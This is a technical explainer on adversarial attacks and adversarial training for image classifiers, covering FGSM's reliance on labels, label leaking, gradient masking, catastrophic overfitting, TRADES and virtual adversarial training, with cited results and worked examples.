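The absolute values of the factors p_k − y_k add up to 2(1 − p_y), which is 0.02 if the model gives the labelled class a probability of 0.99 and 1.98 if it gives that class 0.01. So the gradient should be much smaller on images that the model classifies correctly and confidently than on images that it gets wrong.

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, measured the squared length of the gradient on CIFAR-10 test images. For a network with no defence, it averaged 23.6 on correctly classified images and about 7,400 on misclassified ones. For an adversarially trained network, the averages were 0.4 and 28.9. The logit gradients may also differ between the two groups of images, so p_k − y_k may not account for the whole gap.

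A small gradient doesn't hinder FGSM unless the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model for which almost every entry of the gradient was rounded to zero, so PGD had almost no gradient to use and the model looked robust. Dividing all the logits by a constant restored the gradient without changing any prediction, and gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) gives a similar account of defensive distillation, which pushes the true class's probability towards 1 and therefore p_y − 1 towards 0.

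The true label is therefore the label most likely to make the gradient vanish when the model is confidently right. With a wrong label, the factor would be close to −1 for that label's class and close to 1 for the predicted class.

Attackers can avoid cross-entropy's shrinking gradient by choosing a different loss. The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the labelled class. Its gradient contains no probabilities, so it doesn't shrink as p_y approaches 1. Croce and Hein's variant, the DLR loss, divides this difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change the loss. Both losses still contain y, so the attack depends on a label even without cross-entropy.

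### Does the method need a true label?

The argument that the fast gradient method needs ground truth has four premises:

1. The method moves the input along the gradient of the loss.
2. The loss compares the model's output with y, so the gradient has no value until y has one.
3. y is the correct answer for the input.
4. The correct answer has to come from outside the model.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) write in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that adversarial training with a supervised loss requires labels because "the label appears in the cost function" that the perturbation is meant to maximize. Their claim is about training, which uses the label twice, to build the perturbation and to teach the model the right answer. It covers only supervised losses, and later in the paper they use a perturbation computed from the input x alone.

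The third premise is the doubtful one. Goodfellow and colleagues used the correct labels as y, but the formula works with any label. The conclusion that the method "needs a label" could therefore mean three different things.

The attack's dependence on labels could mean that the attacker has to use some label y, and the formula supports this reading. Without the label, the gradient reduces to Σ_k p_k ∇_x z_k. The classifier's predictions don't determine this sum, because adding the same function of x to every logit would change it but leave all the probabilities the same. In the three-class example, the sum is (0.544, 0.311), and following its signs leads to (1.3, 0.8), where the model still predicts class 1.

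It could also mean that y has to differ from the model's current output distribution. The formula supports this too, because if y = p, every factor p_k − y_k is zero, which makes the gradient zero. Apart from rounding, a one-hot label always meets this condition, since softmax never gives any class a probability of exactly 1.

The formula does not support the other possible reading, that y must be the true label. Changing a correct prediction requires lowering the model's score for the class it predicts. When the prediction is correct, that class is also the true one, so an attacker who used the predicted class without knowing the true label would compute the same gradient.

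In some cases, using the true label distribution would even prevent the attack. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) point out in *Virtual Adversarial Training* that a one-hot label approximates this distribution, which nobody knows. If a smudged digit is a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 7 with probability 0.3, a model that had learned this perfectly would output the same probabilities. Using the true distribution as y would then make the gradient zero, while a one-hot label for either digit would give the attacker a direction to follow.

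A true one-hot label guarantees that a short enough step will lower the probability of the correct answer, whatever the model currently predicts, as long as the gradient isn't zero. An attacker who uses any other label is relying on the model being right.

### Building an attack and scoring it

Even if an attacker builds adversarial examples without true labels, someone needs those labels to count the model's errors. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2017 NIPS competition, where each program in the untargeted contest received images and a budget but no labels. The organisers had made the labels by running a pretrained classifier on newly collected images and checking its answers by hand. They gave an attack one point each time a defending classifier's output differed from the true label.

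The winning momentum attack fooled the defences 78% of the time, compared with 35% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. The winners' formula uses the true label to compute the gradient, but their program never received one, so it must have used something else, presumably the source networks' own prediction. Attacks also scored points for images that a defence would have misclassified anyway.

How much ground truth the scorer needs depends on the definition of an adversarial example. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions by what they compare with the model's prediction on the altered input x′:

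- Prediction change compares it with the model's prediction on the original input x, and needs no ground truth.
- Corrupted instance compares it with the true label of x.
- Error region compares it with the true label of x′.

Only the error-region definition guarantees that the model has misclassified the perturbed input, which is why Diochnos and colleagues recommend it. It is also the hardest to use. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that researchers usually can't measure it because they don't have labels for perturbed inputs.

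The three definitions agree if the model classified x correctly and the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. Otherwise they can differ considerably. Diochnos and colleagues studied simple rules that check whether certain bits in a random string are all 1, and found that the measured robustness of a learned rule sometimes differed significantly between definitions.

It's usually reasonable to assume that a small change to an image leaves its true label the same. Goodfellow and colleagues relied on this assumption in adversarial training, which they compared to having a labeller who copies labels from nearby points. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that the copied labels are sometimes wrong, because a perturbation can distort what the image shows, and that these errors add noise to the training labels.

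In practice, most scoring uses the true label of the original image. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, define the attack success rate as the share of correctly classified images that the model gets wrong after the attack. They attack only those images, so accuracy after the attack is

adversarial accuracy = standard accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

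Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack fools it on 450 of them. The attack success rate is 50% (450 of 900), and the adversarial accuracy is 45% (450 of 1,000). Now suppose the attack also changes the prediction on 80 of the 100 misclassified images, in 60 cases to the right answer. Someone scoring the attack without labels would count 530 changed predictions, or 53%, and couldn't tell that 60 of them were corrections. The model's error rate on all 1,000 attacked images would be 49%.

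### Inputs the model already gets wrong

If the correct answer in the three-class example is class 2, the model's original prediction of class 1 is a mistake. Of the three possible labels, only the true one makes the attack lower the probability of the correct answer. It raises the probability of class 1 from 0.592 to 0.718, which makes the mistake worse but doesn't change the prediction. Using class 1 as the label moves the input to (0.7, 0.8), where the model correctly predicts class 2. Using class 3 raises the probability of class 2 slightly, from 0.359 to 0.370.

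Some attackers use PGD to lower the loss on the true label instead of raising it, so that the model correctly classifies inputs it would otherwise get wrong. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) calls these slightly altered inputs "hypocritical examples". The attacker wants a bad model to pass its tests before deployment.

With an L∞ budget of 8/255, this attack raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a normally trained network from 94.4% to 100%. A network trained on data with 90% noisy labels went from 9.8% to 100%. This attack does need ground truth, because the attacker must know the correct label to make the model predict it. The gradient formula is the same as before, so this need comes from the attacker's goal.

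Misclassified images are harder to set aside in adversarial training than in scoring. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, point out that the usual definition of an adversarial example applies only to correctly classified inputs, which leaves attacked versions of the others "undefined". To test whether those versions matter, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and collected the 13% of training images that it got wrong and an equal number that it got right. They then retrained the network, leaving one set or the other unperturbed. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed drastically reduced the network's final robustness, while doing the same with the correctly classified images had only a slight effect.

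The strength of the attack on the misclassified images hardly mattered, since replacing PGD with FGSM for that set gave almost the same robustness. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reports, however, that when training relied on fast attacks throughout, attacked versions of misclassified images made it unstable and lowered robust accuracy. Simply removing them didn't improve the results.

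### When the recorded label is wrong

Test sets contain wrong labels too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten datasets and had people check them. It estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across the ten datasets. In the ImageNet validation set, which researchers often use for testing, it found 2,916 errors, or about 6%.

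Suppose a dataset labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, and the model correctly classifies it as a cat. FGSM with the recorded label normally lowers the probability of "dog" and raises that of "cat", the correct answer. Scoring against the same label counts an error both before and after the attack. The attack success rate excludes this image because it covers only images for which the model's original prediction matches the recorded label.

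If the model says "dog", the image does count towards that rate, because the prediction matches the dataset's incorrect label. The attack lowers the model's confidence in "dog" as intended, and if the prediction changes to "cat", the correct class, the scorer records a successful attack.

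## Using a predicted or target class in place of the true label

An attacker who doesn't have the true label can use another class instead. Kurakin and colleagues tried several substitutes on ImageNet, even though it has labels. They had noticed that adversarial training with the true label could make a network look much more robust than it was, and they wanted an attack without this problem.

### Four one-step variants

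Each variant takes a single step of size ε under the L∞ norm.

- The predicted-class attack uses x′ = x + ε·sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y_pred)), where y_pred is the class that the model ranks first for x.
- The least-likely-class attack uses x′ = x − ε·sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y_LL)), where y_LL is the class that the model ranks last. This is the one-step version of the iterative attack described earlier.
- The random-class attack uses the same formula as the least-likely-class attack, but with a class drawn at random.
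- The maximum-entropy attack uses x′ = x + ε·sign(∇_x H), where H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k is the entropy of the model's probabilities. H is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share.

The maximum-entropy attack has no y in it at all, since entropy depends only on the model's output.

When the model classifies x correctly, the predicted-class attack is the same as FGSM with the true label. When the model is wrong, the predicted-class gradient has an extra term compared with true-label FGSM, ∇_x z_true − ∇_x z_pred, which pushes the true class's logit up relative to the predicted one. For a network with 77% accuracy, the two attacks can differ on only 23% of the images.

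The three-class example shows how the variants compare. At x = (1, 0.5) the model gives the classes probabilities of 0.592, 0.359 and 0.049, so it predicts class 1 and ranks class 3 last. With ε = 0.3, the results are:

| Attack | Class used | New input | New probabilities | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 1 | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.451, 0.499, 0.050 | Class 2 |
| Least likely class | 3 | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.553, 0.335, 0.112 | Class 1 |
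| Random class, if the draw is 2 | 2 | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.451, 0.499, 0.050 | Class 2 |
| Maximum entropy | none | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.553, 0.335, 0.112 | Class 1 |

The step towards class 3 more than doubles that class's probability, but the classifier still predicts class 1. The step lowers both inputs equally, so class 1 keeps its lead of 0.5 over class 2, and class 3 would overtake class 1 only if ε were above 0.83. The predicted-class attack needs an ε of just over 0.25 to change the prediction.

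The maximum-entropy attack fails here for a similar reason. Differentiating the entropy gives

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (ln p_k + H)

so the attack pushes down the logit of any class whose probability is above exp(−H) and pushes up the rest. In the example exp(−H) is 0.438, which puts class 1 above the threshold and the other two below it. Class 3 gets the stronger upward push of the two, although class 2 is much closer to winning. The step raises the entropy from 0.83 to 0.94, as intended, but a less certain model can still give the same answer.

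### How a label leaks

The problem that Kurakin and colleagues found in adversarial training arises in four steps:

1. The training code computes a perturbation from the image, the current weights and the true label y.
2. It then trains the network to output y for the perturbed image.
3. The one-step formula produces a simple, predictable pattern that depends on y, so the network can lower its loss by learning to recognise the pattern.
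4. An evaluator who builds the test images with FGSM and the true label adds the same kind of pattern, which gives the network a clue to the right answer.

In a two-class linear model with y equal to +1 or −1, the FGSM perturbation is −yε·sign(w), so there are only two possible patterns, one for each label. Identifying the pattern added to an image would therefore reveal its label. The linear model can't use this clue itself, because each pattern always lowers its score for the true class, but a deep network can develop a separate detector for the patterns.

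Kurakin and colleagues call the effect label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial example built with the true label but misclassifies a corresponding one built without it. If enough labels leak, accuracy on adversarial images can rise above accuracy on clean ones.

This happened on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues trained one Inception v3 network on FGSM images and another on least-likely-class images, then tested each with the attack used in its training. (Budgets are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.)

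| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM attack at ε = 8 raised the FGSM-trained network's accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. The network had misclassified 23.4% of the clean images, so the attack must have corrected at least half of its mistakes. The least-likely-class network was less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at every perturbation budget.

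The definition doesn't specify which label-free attack to use for the comparison. If the attack uses the predicted class, a label can leak only on an image that the model originally got wrong, because both attacks produce the same image when the original prediction is correct. If it uses the least likely class, a label can also leak on an image that the model originally got right.

Leaking also requires the loss to curve sharply, so it couldn't happen in a network whose loss was close to linear over a distance of ε. The gradient at x guarantees that a very short FGSM step raises the loss on the true label. For the full step to turn a wrong answer into a right one, the loss would normally have to rise at first and then fall below its starting value within that distance.

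Kurakin and colleagues found that label leaking disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to predict. They also retested the adversarially trained MNIST classifier from 2014 and found that it leaked labels too, at most 79 of the 10,000 in the test set, with ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because FGSM still caused far more errors than the leaks prevented, so accuracy never rose above the clean level at the budgets they list.

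### The advice, and what attack libraries do

Kurakin and colleagues advise against evaluating robustness with FGSM or any other one-step method that uses the true label. They recommend replacing the true label with the model's predicted class, or comparing the model's full output distributions before and after the perturbation. For training, they recommend using the least likely class or a random class.

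The CleverHans library follows the advice on evaluation by default. If the caller passes no label to its fast gradient function, the code uses the model's top-ranked class as y, which is meant to avoid label leaking, according to the documentation. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another open-source library, has the same default.

Two people can therefore run "FGSM" on the same model and get different results, depending on whether they pass the true label. The default may correct some of the model's mistakes, which makes the model look more accurate under attack. The results match if both people attack only the images that the model originally classifies correctly. This restriction also prevents accuracy under attack from exceeding clean accuracy, but it doesn't make the one-step attack stronger.

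### Results that complicate the advice

The predicted class works much less well in training than in testing. Kurakin and colleagues trained several ImageNet networks for 90,000 steps, each on a different kind of one-step adversarial example, and tested all of them with FGSM and the true label.

| Training examples | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
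| Predicted class | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Maximum entropy | 76.4% | 62.8% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |

Training on predicted-class examples improved accuracy at ε = 2 by only 2.5 points, from 40.7% to 43.2%. This is surprising because a predicted-class example is identical to an FGSM example whenever the network classifies the clean image correctly. The large gap between the predicted-class and FGSM results must therefore come from training images that the network misclassified. Kurakin and colleagues don't explain the gap. Label leaking inflates the FGSM result, but it can't fully explain the gap, because the networks trained on random-class and least-likely-class examples also did far better than the one trained on predicted-class examples.

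Those two target-class networks also became more accurate as ε grew from 2 to 8, and at ε = 8 the random-class network was slightly above its clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues attribute similar rises in their plots to label leaking. If they're right, a network can respond to the clue in a true-label test even though its training examples never contained one.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) report a stronger case of this in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 using only clean images and least-likely-class examples. It scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% on FGSM images at ε = 16. An iterative attack at only ε = 4 reduced its accuracy to 9.2%, so the FGSM score was a poor measure of the network's robustness.

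Na and colleagues argue that leaking is a natural result of one-step adversarial training, whichever label the attack uses. They found a slightly negative correlation between the loss gradient at a clean image and the gradient at its FGSM version for perturbations of about 1 to 3 pixel levels. Moving further in the original direction therefore lowers the loss after its initial rise, as leaking requires. They also found that gradients at images made by targeting the least likely class closely resembled those at FGSM images, so training on one kind of image affects the other.

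This result weakens the claim that the network has to learn a code from true-label examples. The advice about testing is unaffected, because Na and colleagues saw the high accuracy when they used the true label to build the test images.

Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, objected to the advice about training. They argued that adversarial training needs strong attacks and that FGSM, which uses the true label, was the strongest of the three attacks they compared. They saved a CIFAR-100 network after every epoch of ordinary training, built adversarial images on each saved copy, and tested the best version of the network on all of these images. FGSM lowered its accuracy more than the least-likely-class and random-class attacks did over a wide range of perturbation budgets. The ordering was the same for networks trained on each of the three attacks, so they used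 FGSM in their own method.

On ImageNet the ordering was different. In experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, one undefended Inception v3 network kept 27% to 31% accuracy under the least-likely-class attack, and another kept 37% to 41% under FGSM. The two networks had trained for different lengths of time, but the one with higher clean accuracy did worse under attack, so the extra training is unlikely to explain the gap. The choice of label that makes the attack stronger seems to depend on the dataset and the network.

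The two groups also define label leaking differently. Vivek and colleagues describe it as higher accuracy on large perturbations than on small ones. By that definition, Kurakin and colleagues' least-likely-class network leaks, although they present it as free of leaking, because its accuracy rose from 72.8% at ε = 2 to 73.4% at ε = 8. Kurakin and colleagues' original definition is more useful, since accuracy can rise with ε because a long step overshoots, even when the perturbation contains no information about the label.

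### Gradient masking

Replacing the true label keeps FGSM perturbations from leaking it into the training data, but one-step training still leaves networks vulnerable to iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step adversarial examples that targeted the least likely class. It classified about 74% of images correctly under the one-step attack at ε = 16, but only 1.5% under the iterative version of the same attack, hardly better than the 0.7% of an undefended network.

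Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that when a flexible network is trained on images from a one-step attack, it can reduce its loss on them in two ways. It can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much. Or its loss surface can become so curved around each training image that the gradient points in a poor direction, and the attack misses damaging perturbations that still exist. Researchers call this second outcome gradient masking. Both outcomes lower the training loss, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

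To check the least-likely-class network for masking, Tramèr and colleagues compared the losses reached by one-step and iterative attacks on 1,000 test images. On average, the one-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on a standard Inception v3 and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The trained network's gradient was a worse guide to the loss further from the input, even though its average length was greater, at 0.17 compared with 0.10 in the standard network.

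Attacks built on other networks exposed the weakness. The trained network misclassified 26.6% of the images built with its own gradient, but 36.3% of those built on an undefended Inception v4. One would expect a robust network to misclassify more of the images built with its own gradient, because an attacker with the network's weights has more information. Training had made the attack itself weaker, since images built on the trained network fooled the undefended Inception v4 31.1% of the time, while images built on a standard Inception v3 fooled it 39.2% of the time.

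Gradient masking and label leaking both arise because the network's own weights determine the perturbations it trains on. Training can make those perturbations less harmful, which is masking, or make them helpful, which is leaking. Using a predicted or target class in place of the true label can remove the clue to the correct answer, but the gradient still depends on the weights, so masking remains possible.

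Tramèr and colleagues therefore took some of the perturbations from other, fixed networks, so training couldn't weaken them. They also proposed an attack that gets around masking by first taking a small random step, which moves the image out of the sharply curved region to where the gradient is a better guide. The attack still computes only one gradient.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A random step also helped the defender. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, starting each attack from a random point within the budget instead of from the original image. They tested the networks with a strong PGD attack of 50 steps and 10 random restarts, at a budget of 8/255.

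| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

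All five networks used the true label, so the difference between 0% and 44% comes entirely from the starting point. Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. A network can train normally for many epochs and then lose almost all its robustness to multi-step attacks while its accuracy on FGSM images rises sharply. In their experiments, the version without a random start reached 38.9% accuracy under PGD when they stopped training early.

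The random start doesn't always prevent the collapse. The collapse returned with a step of 16/255, and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that the method also fails at larger budgets. At ε = 16/255, it reached 22.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7% for multi-step training. According to the paper, random starts work because, when followed by clipping, they make the perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. The paper rejects the idea that they work by making the examples more diverse.

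### Does the collapsed network read the label?

He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, connect the collapse directly to labels. Their collapsed CIFAR-10 network scored 75.9% on clean images, 99.3% on FGSM images and 0.1% on PGD images. The higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones looks like a far more extreme version of the leaking on ImageNet.

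To test whether the network was inferring the label from the perturbation, the researchers assigned each image a random label, built an FGSM perturbation from it, and counted how often the network output that label. Random guessing would match it 10% of the time, and a working attack should make matches rarer, because FGSM is supposed to lower the probability of whatever label it uses. A network trained with ε = 16/255 output the random label more than 90% of the time, so the image itself had little effect on the output.

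They also took one test image and ran FGSM with each of the ten classes as the label, gradually increasing the step size. Small steps fooled the network as usual, but as the step approached the full ε, the network began to output the class used to compute the perturbation. The loss for that class therefore rises and then falls, which is necessary for label leaking.

Part of the network seems to specialise in this task. When He and colleagues removed a single channel from the first layer, the one whose activity varied most, accuracy on FGSM images dropped from 99.3% to 13.0%, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

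The evidence is weaker at the usual budget of ε = 8/255, where the network output the random label at most about 40% of the time. That rate is well above chance, but low enough that other explanations remain plausible.

*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, presented in 2025, looked for the label information itself and found that some of it transfers between images after the collapse. Adding one image's perturbation to a different image can make the network much more likely to output the intended class. The paper's defence computes a pattern for each class on a plain grey image, then randomly adds or subtracts that pattern before running the attack, so that the pattern is no longer a reliable clue.

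*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the perturbations to backdoor triggers. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network later outputs a chosen class whenever the pattern appears. The attack used in fast adversarial training may produce a weak trigger for each class without anyone planting one.

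To test this idea, they added a term to the training objective that pushed each perturbation away from the average for its class. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, ordinary random-start training ended at 0% accuracy under ten-step PGD. With the extra term, it ended at 34.0% and never collapsed. This supports the trigger explanation but isn't conclusive, because the extra term could have stabilised training in some way other than by disrupting the class-wide pattern.

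The misclassified images that made fast training unstable in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* may also play a part. The paper links them to perturbations that lose their effect, which leads to the collapse. The true and predicted labels differ on these images, so an FGSM perturbation computed from the true label can carry information about that label that the network's prediction lacks.

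Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, explains catastrophic overfitting without giving the label a special role. Pan saved a network every 100 batches while training it on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Between two consecutive checkpoints, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero.

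Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones removed 69% to 77% of the robustness but changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, so nothing in the training loss would push the weights back. This path shows the ambiguity that Tramèr and colleagues described in theory.

According to Pan, the training attack has no effect by the end of training, so the network is in effect training on clean images. An earlier paper by He and colleagues had argued against this view. A network unaffected by the perturbations would score about the same on FGSM images as on clean ones, but theirs scored 23 points higher on the FGSM images. The collapsed network of Zhao and colleagues fits Pan's description better, at least on test images, where it scored 76.6% under FGSM and 80.8% without an attack. These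 experiments used different budgets and starting points, and it's quite possible that some collapsed networks use label information in the perturbation while others are mostly unaffected by it.

### One-step training in 2026

Researchers have mostly kept the true label in the training attack and tried to prevent the collapse in other ways. *SORA* (2026) groups many of the remedies by strategy, including random noise, regularization and step sizes that adapt during training. These methods used to be hard to compare because each paper used its own network and training schedule. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained them under the same conditions. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced.

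| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
| Label information elimination | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| NuAT, which penalizes changes in the output | 50.1% | 2,937 s |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

The best one-step methods beat ordinary PGD training and came within half a point of PGD training with averaged weights, while taking well under half the time. Methods that remove label information are therefore competitive, but so is NuAT, which doesn't target the label.

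The benchmark understates the collapse. Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on a validation set, so the result for plain FGSM reflects its robustness before the failure. The random-start result also varies a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs, compared with about 0.2 for the two best one-step methods.

Pan's later method detects and reverses the collapse. After each epoch, the training code measures PGD accuracy on the validation set and, if it has fallen too far below its best value, replaces the current weights with their running average. On CIFAR-10, the underlying one-step method collapsed in half of its runs without this safeguard and in none with it. With the safeguard, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, nearly the same as PGD training with averaged weights. On CIFAR-100, it reached 27.15%, 0.25 points above the multi-step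 reference, with about half the computation.

The safeguard works only if the test is strong enough. After the collapse in Pan's experiments, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the network. A developer who checked only with the three-step attack would have concluded that training was going well.

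## Comparing the model's output with itself when there is no label

A pseudo-label keeps only the model's top class and discards the rest of its output. An attacker with no label could instead use all the probabilities and look for the small perturbation that changes them most. The loss then uses p, the model's full output distribution at the original input, in place of the label. This idea led to a successful training method, but a single fast gradient step can't find the perturbation.

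### Why the gradient is zero

With p(x) as a fixed target, the loss is the cross-entropy between p(x) and the output at the perturbed input x′. Subtracting the entropy of p(x), which is a constant, turns it into the KL divergence:

KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) = Σ_k p_k(x) ln( p_k(x) / p_k(x′) )

The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the earlier gradient formula applies with y = p(x):

∇_x′ KL = Σ_k (p_k(x′) − p_k(x)) ∇z_k(x′)

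At x′ = x every difference in brackets is zero, and so is the gradient. FGSM then takes the sign of zero and leaves the image unchanged, while the L2 version divides by zero. (Rounding errors can leave tiny nonzero entries, which the sign function would blow up into a full-sized step in a meaningless direction.)

A divergence is never negative and equals zero when the two distributions are equal, so it has a minimum at x′ = x. If it is smooth in x′, its gradient there is zero, whichever divergence is used and whether or not the model uses softmax.

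The target p(x) has to stay fixed as x′ changes. If it changed along with x′, the KL divergence would be zero everywhere. The cross-entropy would become the entropy of the output, and its gradient would give the maximum-entropy attack.

### A noisy start or a hard label

One remedy is to start slightly away from x. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, did this in TRADES, an adversarial training method that minimizes

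J(θ, x, y) + (1/λ) · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))

where the maximum is over all x′ within the budget. The first term uses the true label and the second doesn't. To find x′, the training code adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel and then takes several sign steps up the gradient, ten of them on CIFAR-10. *Torchattacks* (2020), an open-source attack library, offers the same procedure as a stand-alone attack.

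Random noise gives the attack a direction, but not always a useful one. In a two-class model with a linear score, let s be the logit in favour of the predicted class. The slope of the KL divergence with respect to s is the predicted class's probability at x′ minus its probability at x. If the noise happens to raise s, the slope is positive, so the attack raises s further and makes the model more confident. If the noise lowers s, the slope is negative, and the attack lowers s further, toward the decision boundary.

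Replacing p with a hard label for its top class avoids both problems, because it gives the predicted-class attack of the previous section. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) built perturbations this way, although they still trained the network on the KL divergence. They knew the noisy start had worked for TRADES, but hard labels worked better in their experiments.

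### Virtual adversarial training

Second derivatives offer another way to find a direction. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, introduced a training method based on them, and Miyato and colleagues developed it further in 2017. They call it virtual adversarial training (VAT) because the model's own output acts as a "virtual" label. The objective is

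(loss on the labelled inputs) + α · (average of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r_v)) over all inputs)

Here r_v is the perturbation of L2 length at most ε that makes the KL divergence largest. The second term doesn't use labels, so the average can include any number of unlabelled images. Reducing this term makes the model's output change less around each image. The 2017 experiments all used α = 1, which left ε as the main setting to tune.

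The code treats both p(x) and r_v as constants when it updates the weights. When Uesato and colleagues trained on unlabelled images without fixing the target p(x), the network learned to give every class the same probability on those images. This made the divergence zero, but test accuracy stayed close to chance.

**The second-order approximation.** Near r = 0 the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so the first term that survives in a Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

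KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to r. For a softmax classifier, rᵀHr equals the variance of the logit changes ∇z_k·r, with each class weighted by its probability p_k. A variance makes sense here because r alters the output only by changing the differences between logits.

Among all perturbations of length ε, the quadratic term is largest when r points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. The predicted divergence is then ½ε²λ₁.

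In the earlier three-class example, at x = (1, 0.5), H has rows (0.345, −0.120) and (−0.120, 0.311). Its eigenvalues are 0.450 and 0.207, and the dominant eigenvector is (−0.755, 0.656). A step of length 0.4 in that direction moves the input to (0.698, 0.762) and changes the prediction from class 1 to class 2. The L2 fast gradient step with class 1 as a hard label points only about 7 degrees away from this eigenvector.

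**Power iteration.** A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so H would have more than nine million entries, and the time needed to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of inputs. VAT avoids computing H:

1. Draw a random unit vector d.
2. Compute g, the gradient of the KL divergence at x + ξd, where ξ is tiny (10⁻⁶ in the 2017 experiments).
3. Replace d with g/‖g‖₂.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run K times, then set r_v = εd.

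Step 2 works because the gradient near a minimum is approximately H times the displacement, so g ≈ ξHd. A finite-difference estimate like this normally needs gradients at two points, but the gradient at x is known to be zero, which is also why the fast gradient step fails here. VAT therefore needs one fewer backward pass.

Multiplying d by H scales its component along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. Repeated multiplication therefore turns d towards the dominant eigenvector, unless d started perpendicular to it. In the three-class example, each multiplication more than doubles the dominant component relative to the other.

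In practice one round was enough. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error rate was 14.18% with K = 1, 14.19% with K = 2 and 14.25% with K = 4. Miyato and colleagues infer that λ₁ was much larger than the next eigenvalue, but warn that this might not hold for other models and data. With K = 1 the formula becomes

r_v = ε·g/‖g‖₂

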